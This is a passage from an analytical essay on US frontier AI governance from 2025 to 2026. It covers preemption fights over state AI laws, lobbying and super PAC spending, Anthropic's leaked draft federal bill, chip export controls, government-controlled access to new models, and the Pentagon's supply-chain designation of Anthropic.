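A spending threshold goes out of date too. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research already spends far less than Anthropic. If costs at the top keep rising, the rule will cover more and more companies that follow the leaders, though they will all still have a billion dollars to spend. A fixed compute threshold does more harm as it ages, because training costs fall, as Narayanan and Kapoor described. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, has noted that targeting the most compute-intensive models automatically exempts smaller developers,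 but this is true only while such training remains expensive.

Regulators can usually learn more from a company's compute than from its accounts, and learn it sooner. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when better models came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could watch who was buying chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model would do. Ball and Ramakrishnan include planned spending, which helps, but a regulator would have to trust or inspect the company's budget.

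Somebody must also have the power to change an old threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. California's legislature has to pass a new law to act on the reassessment, and the companies that lobbied over SB 53 can lobby again.

The more serious gap is that a dangerous model may eventually cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this and have no good answer for what to do if many small developers can make such models. They suggest strengthening likely targets, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, and argue that the largest companies would still need special rules. That seems right, but it means that regulating entities would address only the first companies to reach a dangerous ability, not those that catch up years later.

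A threshold could discourage growth if crossing it were expensive. Suppose a company spends $980 million a year on research, and spending another $30 million would take it over the threshold and add $10 million in compliance costs. The company might wait a year to spend the $30 million, but it would probably not give up a plan to spend $3 billion. A company could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot.

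The choice between a spending threshold and a revenue threshold affects entrants more. If a start-up with no sales raised $3 billion from investors and spent it quickly, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover it in its first year. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. A revenue threshold is therefore better for encouraging new competitors, but a spending threshold is more likely to catch a dangerous project before it has customers.

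### Duties that travel through contracts

These laws may still affect exempt companies through the companies they deal with. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. A developer that sells access to its model might therefore require customers to report accidents within a day, and a small customer would need somebody available to do it. A bank might also ask a small supplier for the same safety documents that it gets from OpenAI. Regulating entities doesn't remove this problem, which Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss.

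How far duties spread depends on what the large company is liable for. SB 53 mainly punishes a developer for its own missing documents, false statements and broken promises, so the developer has little reason to supervise everyone who uses its model. The trade groups still wanted an explicit provision that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially changed. SB 1047 would have spread duties much further by requiring data centre operators to question customers about their plans before renting them chips.

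Providers can also pass on information through the same contracts. The EU requires most providers of general-purpose models to tell the businesses that build on them what the models can and can't do. This information may save money for a 12-person company, which could never test a frontier model thoroughly. If the company builds on an open-weight model whose provider is exempt from that duty, it avoids the provider's fees but may have to do more of the testing itself.

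## The campaign to override state AI laws

A company that dislikes a state's AI law can fight it in the state capital or ask Congress to override it. Such an override is called preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also decide how much state law to displace. It can set a floor, such as the federal minimum wage, and let states require more, or it can set a ceiling and forbid states to go further than the federal law.

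Preemption doesn't always favour incumbents. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating fares and routes, so no state could give a favoured local airline the protection that Congress had just removed.

The usual argument for preempting state AI laws is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry want to avoid this "patchwork". Small companies would gain the most from a single rule, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on them, but this applies mainly to laws about uses of AI, such as hiring. The frontier laws in California and New York already exempt nearly all small companies, so overriding those laws would mostly relieve large companies.

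### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The bill exempted state laws that made it easier to deploy AI, so a state could have removed rules but not added them. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) reviewed state laws by subject and estimated how likely the moratorium was to void each one. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, concluded that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to cover many laws on other technologies that use algorithms.

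The moratorium also raised a constitutional problem, which Hung (2026) examines. Congress can regulate companies and override state laws that conflict with its own, but the "anti-commandeering" doctrine bars it from giving orders to state legislatures. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting, because it regulated the states rather than private conduct. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules for AI companies looks similar to that law, although its defenders could argue that it gave companies a right to be free of state regulation.

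Albergotti (2025) reported in May, in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium. In a newspaper essay in June, Amodei argued that a ten-year moratorium was far too long for a technology that changes so fast. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he asked instead for a national rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods and release criteria.

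On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. It was less unpopular than the vote suggests, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then voted to remove it. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it, and Congress had no majority for overriding the states without offering anything in return.

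### Attempts without a majority

Republicans in Congress tried again on 20 November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, noted a few days later that nobody had published the proposed text. The attempt failed, even though a provision in such a bill is hard to vote against because members who object to it have to put the whole defence budget at risk.

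President Trump then signed an executive order in December. An executive order can't void a state statute, although Birhane and co-authors, whose study of industry influence appears below, describe this one as banning state AI regulation. It told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion fund for rural broadband from states whose AI laws the administration considered burdensome. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

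*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a draft of the order, leaked in November 2025, blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in almost the same words a month earlier. So the administration wanted to override SB 53 because it thought a company had captured the lawmakers. Many of the law's supporters thought other companies had captured the administration.

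The White House could also stop a state law without overriding it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. The administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator from his own party, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

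### Federal rules in exchange

The bills of 2026 offered something in return for preemption. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency and audits among the draft's main provisions. The draft also included whistleblower protections and tougher penalties for fraud that uses AI.

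In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

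The three-year limit makes the override harder to entrench. Opponents of a permanent override would have to get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president, while opponents of one that expires only have to prevent its renewal. The companies that benefit must win a second time, possibly in a Congress that likes them less. The Venetian law of 1297, by contrast, required large majorities for its own repeal.

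Even three years of preemption could do damage. Khan warns that preemption could take effect immediately, while the federal rules would depend on tests and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. If the assessors needed two years to get ready, companies would face neither state rules nor working federal ones for two of those years.

LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

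By then a dozen congressional aides had been on an industry-funded trip to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws (Shaw 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Aides who have to write rules for data centres should probably talk to the people who run them, and Shaw doesn't connect the trip to any particular clause. But a consumer group or a state attorney general's office would struggle to pay for such a trip.

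Delay also hurt the opponents of regulation, because a company that blocks a moderate federal law may get several state laws instead. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May 2026 that these opponents had spent a year trying to keep Washington from governing AI at all, partly by stalling a federal framework. Meanwhile, Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315.

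### Who paid

In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments to elect candidates friendly to AI development. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future's main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The group wanted one national policy instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs and had put about $65 million into them by February 2026, largely for state elections.

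That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one a Democrat and one a Republican. The group supports AI safety rules and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger.

Twenty million dollars was about five hours' revenue for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Leading the Future's first $100 million was less than a seventh of one per cent of what Amazon alone planned to spend on capital projects that year. Companies of this size can easily afford political spending, so the amounts are weak evidence of how much they care.

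Ordinary lobbying cost even less. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, including privacy and children's safety in Meta's case, but exclude lobbying in the states.

The money seems out of proportion to what the existing frontier laws cost. By the previous section's rough estimate, compliance costs a large developer $10 million a year, so $100 million would pay for ten years of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Donors who spend $100 million are therefore probably more worried about future laws than about SB 53. They may also care about state laws on copyright, children or hiring, which could cost AI companies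 more than a safety framework does.

A super PAC can also affect legislators whom it never opposes. Suppose it spends $3 million against one sponsor of an AI bill, and the sponsor wins anyway. Twenty other legislators may still decide against introducing a similar bill to avoid facing such a campaign themselves. Counting only wins and losses would miss this effect, but it would be very hard to prove because legislators who drop an idea rarely explain why.

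The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Leading the Future and the groups allied with Public First Action had each supported candidates from both parties, so the result was not a clear victory for either side. After a year and a half and well over $100 million, the campaign for preemption had not produced a federal statute.

### The bill that leaked from Anthropic

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had opposed the 2025 moratorium and funded a group that defended state laws, yet its draft would have overridden several of them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws it would have overridden.

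| What states do, or might do | Under the leaked draft |
|---|---|
| Make frontier developers publish safety information | Overridden |
| Make them report incidents | Overridden |
| Require outside evaluation of frontier models | Overridden |
| Suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Forbidden to legislatures and courts |
| Protect children and civil rights | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers | Kept |
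| Hold developers liable under common law | Kept |

The draft would still have regulated developers. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers' models, and notify the department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could choose and pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The danger would also have to meet California's definition of catastrophe. No other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

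The critics concentrated on two weaknesses. One was that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The ban on paying evaluators according to their findings doesn't prevent this, because a developer can hire a different evaluator the next year. Only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an evaluator that lost one as a client could lose a large part of its business. The FRONTIER Act included standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set any.

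The other weakness was the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get than under existing law.

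Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces most of his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what Amodei's June proposals would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices working on the subject. The draft did not include everything the company wanted. He thought Anthropic had to deal with preemption somehow, because some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on state regulation.

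He also defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that an administration could abuse it. This matters for newcomers as well as for Anthropic, because an official who can stop any model without persuading a judge can stop the models of companies the president dislikes. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, accepts that the executive branch had treated Anthropic capriciously, but thinks the company was now mainly trying to protect itself.

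Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a court can issue a temporary order under the workplace law before the employer is notified. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would answer much of this objection and still let a judge correct an abuse.

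In his June essay, Amodei set out Anthropic's position that Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as his framework, and that any override should be "surgical". Whether the draft was consistent with this position depends on what it is compared with. In some respects it required more of developers than California's SB 53, which requires no outside evaluation and gives nobody the power to block a release. Hashim also found that it handled security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. But it was weaker than Amodei's proposals, which would let an agency block a model.

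The larger loss would have been the laws that states had not yet passed. California's existing law had not even required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, so replacing it with federal reporting might have been a small loss. But a ban on suspending models for catastrophic risk would probably have blocked at least part of the "speed limits" that California's attorney general has since proposed. The Commerce Department couldn't tighten the federal rules either, so only Congress could have made them stronger. Companies that preferred the weak rules would then have needed only to keep Congress from acting, which is usually much easier than getting a law passed.

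Anthropic promised to revise the wording on preemption, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said the company wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) wrote that the company, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said he had not read the document, which he described as short of a formal bill. He said some congressional offices had asked for language, and his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete text with overly broad preemption. He also said Anthropic's position had not changed, pointed to his support for tighter laws in several states, and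 promised to join the company's lobbying in person.

Amodei's statement and Cimino's agree that Congress asked and that the preemption went too far. They differ in emphasis, since Cimino had presented the draft as a translation of Amodei's framework, whereas Amodei said the team had exceeded its instructions. If Amodei didn't read the draft, it is poor evidence of what he wanted, though better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company could accept. Mowshowitz argues that legislators treat a company's draft as what it is asking for, so a text that already contains the compromises is a bad place to start bargaining.

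The request matters as much as the draft in judging who shapes the law. Members of Congress who wanted to regulate frontier developers asked one of them, Anthropic, to draft the text. They may have asked because few people outside these companies know how to write such a law. A newspaper published the text before any member had introduced it, outsiders with no stake in Anthropic found its weak points over a weekend, and the company backed down on some of them. Without the leak, the same clauses might have reached Congress under a member's name, and few people would have known where they came from.

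### Counting influence

A single draft shows one company's attempt at influence, but two groups of researchers have tried to describe influence across the industry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

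The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals and neglected others. Sacks and Andreessen fear nearly the opposite. The experts' concern describes the campaign for preemption well, although Wei and colleagues finished their study before that campaign began. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of these practices is, and the experts were reporting their judgements, not measured outcomes.

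In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, tested the list on 25 articles, and then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles, or about 2.5 per article. The most common categories were influence over ideas and public debate, and "elusion of law", their term for violations and contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

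They also found that people most often justified these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation. Supporters of preemption make all three arguments. But these arguments can be right even when they serve a company's interests. The Texas bill that might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement, for example, was red tape.

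Some of the examples are more persuasive than the totals. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs before he became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Birhane and colleagues also cite research which found that people from commercial technology companies supplied 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations about AI, and people from civil society 6%. If legislators learn about AI from newspapers, that imbalance could influence them before any lobbyist contacts them.

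The count of 249 is harder to use. Birhane and colleagues write that they don't try to measure how far capture has occurred. News stories overrepresent conflict, and a company that breaks copyright law is not capturing a regulator in the narrow sense, since the rule still exists and a court may enforce it. Birhane and colleagues are also careless about some details. They describe gifts of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple as contributions to Donald Trump's campaign, but that money went to his inauguration after he had already won. It may still have bought goodwill.

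Neither study compares a law with what it would have been without the companies' influence. The successive drafts of SB 53 come closer to such a comparison, because audits and larger fines disappeared from them while the industry lobbied against those provisions. But legislators with their own doubts might have made some of the same cuts anyway.

### Rich companies on opposite sides

Leading the Future and Anthropic are both extremely well funded, but they paid for opposite sides, whereas the classical account treats the rich as a group with a common interest in the law. Aristotle still called a government an oligarchy when its rich were divided, and many of the oligarchies in book V of the *Politics* fell because the rich quarrelled.

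Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree less than one might expect from the spending. Hashim found that Anthropic's draft handled preemption mostly as the FRONTIER Act did, and Anthropic accepts that a strong enough federal law could replace state ones. OpenAI, whose president helped to fund Leading the Future, published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026. So both companies can accept a national standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws until it exists.

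Google is one of Anthropic's two largest corporate investors. It was among the companies that met the congressional aides in Austin while lobbying for preemption, a few months after Anthropic had paid $20 million to a group on the other side. Google's shareholders therefore had money on both sides and would have done reasonably well whichever position Congress adopted.

Preemption fits the four conditions awkwardly. If the campaign succeeded, it would meet the second, because a few companies would have shaped the law. It would be less likely to meet the third, because overriding SB 53 would not make chips or models any harder for a newcomer to get, and a small developer would be as free of the state rules as OpenAI. The companies would gain from the absence of a law, as Plato's lenders did. An override could close the market only if it also removed rules that help entrants. Utah has a law,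 also Fiefia's work, that lets people take their data from one social network to another. A state could write a similar law for AI assistants, but a broadly worded ban on state AI laws could prevent that.

The division among the companies has helped their opponents, as a split among the notables helped the common people at Cnidos. Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium gave senators an AI developer to cite when others told them that state laws would ruin the industry. But the governors and attorneys general who opposed the moratorium mainly wanted to keep enforcing their own laws, and they would have wanted that even if every AI company had supported the moratorium.

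## Government control of chips and access to models

Federal export law can make chips and models harder to get, which overriding California's SB 53 would not do. The Commerce Department uses export law to decide which foreign companies may buy the best AI chips. In June 2026, the department also used it to decide who could use models that Anthropic had already released.

### Licences for chips

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A company that sells a controlled chip has to apply for a licence. BIS may review the application under a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse it unless the seller gives them a strong reason not to, or case by case, which gives the seller a reasonable chance of approval. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing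 Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that since November 2023 they have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary, even outside China.

BIS ranks chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

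The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled exports of some models' weights. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

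The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 to case-by-case review. The seller must certify that its exports won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American buyers. It may ship to China no more than half the amount of a chip that it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they go to China. Most are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and the government collects its 25% then as an import tariff, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

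In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing (only about 760 H100s) to companies with Chinese headquarters. Data centres that already supply more have 90 days to get a licence.

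The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

### Who wanted the controls, and who gained

Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to allow direct sales to China, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. The December decision gave Nvidia much of what Huang had asked for.

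Anthropic took the opposite side. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei argued for strong controls so that authoritarian governments would not gain a military lead through AI. That spring Anthropic asked the government to keep the Diffusion Rule and strengthen parts of it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs the same chips, so controls that Amodei defends on security grounds also help the company. Later in 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it and Congress didn't pass it, but the January 2026 rule contains a similar priority. The similarity suggests that the bill influenced the rule, although officials who wanted to sell chips to China without angering American buyers might have thought of the idea themselves.

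Nvidia's influence did not last. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes such rules itself, then asks those bodies for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official whom TechSpot quotes, concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Even if Nvidia had won over the Commerce Department, other parts of the government could overrule the department. By then Huang had resigned amid a scandal that also involved Megaspeed, so Nvidia had lost the person who made its case to the president.

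Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that was 80,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Chinese developers will miss them, but sending the same number elsewhere would hardly ease the shortage there. Nvidia can also afford to lose the sales, since its quarterly revenue rose by 103%, according to Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

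The government also had money at stake in these sales, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million. The Treasury still pushed for the tighter rule, though an official who needs revenue may be as reluctant as Nvidia to end a profitable trade.

American cloud companies seem to gain the most from the November rule. Suppose a Malaysian company and Microsoft each plan a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 10,000 advanced chips. The Malaysian company's supplier has to get a licence first, while Microsoft's may only have to report the shipment. The rule therefore makes a scarce resource harder for a competitor to get, which is the third of the four conditions. The second is less clearly met, because officials may favour American companies only out of a belief that they are less likely to let chips reach China. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the American cloud companies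 can say whether they want to keep it.

### The order of June 2026

Developers were the first to restrict access to the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The companies chose the members, who often included their large business customers.

The government then took part in these choices. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced models, but abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

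Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials run classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether the model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, which get the model before the public so they can repair weaknesses in important systems.

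The order is much milder than the mandatory approval that Amodei proposed the same month. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. But that sentence doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

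In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a fair and open process set out in a statute.

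According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials acted after an American company contacted them about the weakness. The law firm doesn't name the company, which may have had a stake in the outcome. If it sells a competing model, officials would have had good reason to check its warning carefully before taking a rival's product off the market, though the warning may still have been correct.

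The legal basis was also new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export as long as the software stayed put. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

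On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations, more than 100 according to 9to5Mac, use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers that the administration approved. OpenAI had agreed to this at the administration's request, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes its objection to making such a process "the long-term default".

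Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had added new safeguards, which it said government researchers had tested and found "extraordinarily strong" (Free Press Journal). Lutnick published no standard that Fable had first failed and then met, so other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid the same treatment.

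### Who chooses the trusted partners

In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. The article, which appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials chose the early customers without formally ruling on the release.

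The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The table shows what outsiders could know about each kind of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | Known criteria | What an excluded company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to sell H200-class chips to China | BIS and other agencies | Chip performance, American supply, security of the buyer | Reapply; the usual law for challenging agencies doesn't apply |
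| Whether a model is "covered" | Director of the NSA | A classified test of hacking ability | The developer can decline to take part |
| Who becomes a trusted partner | The government and the developer | Helping to secure critical infrastructure; no detailed test | Ask to join or wait for general release; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Secretary of commerce | National security; no published technical standard | Apply for a licence or sue |

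The government has good reasons to keep part of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and criminals could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But officials could explain how they choose among hospitals, banks and security companies without revealing any of that.

Companies want to be chosen. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports that outsiders know little about the programme. Suppose two security firms compete for a three-year contract with a chain of hospitals. One gets a new model six weeks early, finds serious flaws in the hospitals' software and wins the contract. When the model reaches the public, the other firm can buy it on the same terms, but it can't bid for the hospitals' contract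 again for three years.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. A company that depends on early access might find it hard to refuse such requests or to criticise the officials who make them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

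According to Lawfare, the department made the designation under two statutes. One lets it exclude a supplier from its own contracts, and the other can reach contracts across the federal government. Both can also restrict the supplier's role in other contractors' work. Officials had publicly used these powers only once before. Lawfare's analysis accepts that Claude raised some real questions about reliability from the government's point of view, but argues that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

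Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation that covers defence contracts. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm before the case was decided (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

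The final rulings split the same way. In August the California court found that the department had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A few days later the government told the appeals court that this ruling had no bearing on the other designation, because the two were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 25 September the appeals court upheld that other designation, two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

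The judges applied different statutes to different decisions, so the rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. Despite winning in California, Anthropic remained subject to the designation that the Washington court upheld.

Anthropic had excellent lawyers and plenty of money, and still could not make the Pentagon accept its terms or remove both designations. This is strong evidence against the idea that a leading developer can make the state do what it wants. It is weaker evidence about control of the market, because the government was refusing to buy from Anthropic and limiting what its contractors could buy, but did not close the company or stop it from selling to other customers. Similarly, Dionysius expelled the Sicilian iron dealer but let him keep his profit.

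### Shared control or a rival power

These events support two accounts of who controls frontier AI. One is that officials and a few favoured companies are coming to share control. Officials decide who gets chips and early access, and well-connected companies get more of both, which gives those companies good reason to keep the officials in power. Lerma similarly profited from royal decisions he helped make. The unpublished criteria for trusted partners and the exclusion for American buyers in the November chip rule both fit this account.

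In the other account, the state is a rival power that can limit any developer, however rich. Anthropic had to switch off its best models within hours. OpenAI's president had helped to fund a large campaign for lighter regulation, but OpenAI still restricted GPT-5.6 Sol when the administration asked it to. The government tightened its rules even though Nvidia's chief executive could lobby the president in person. These decisions are hard to explain as favours to the companies.

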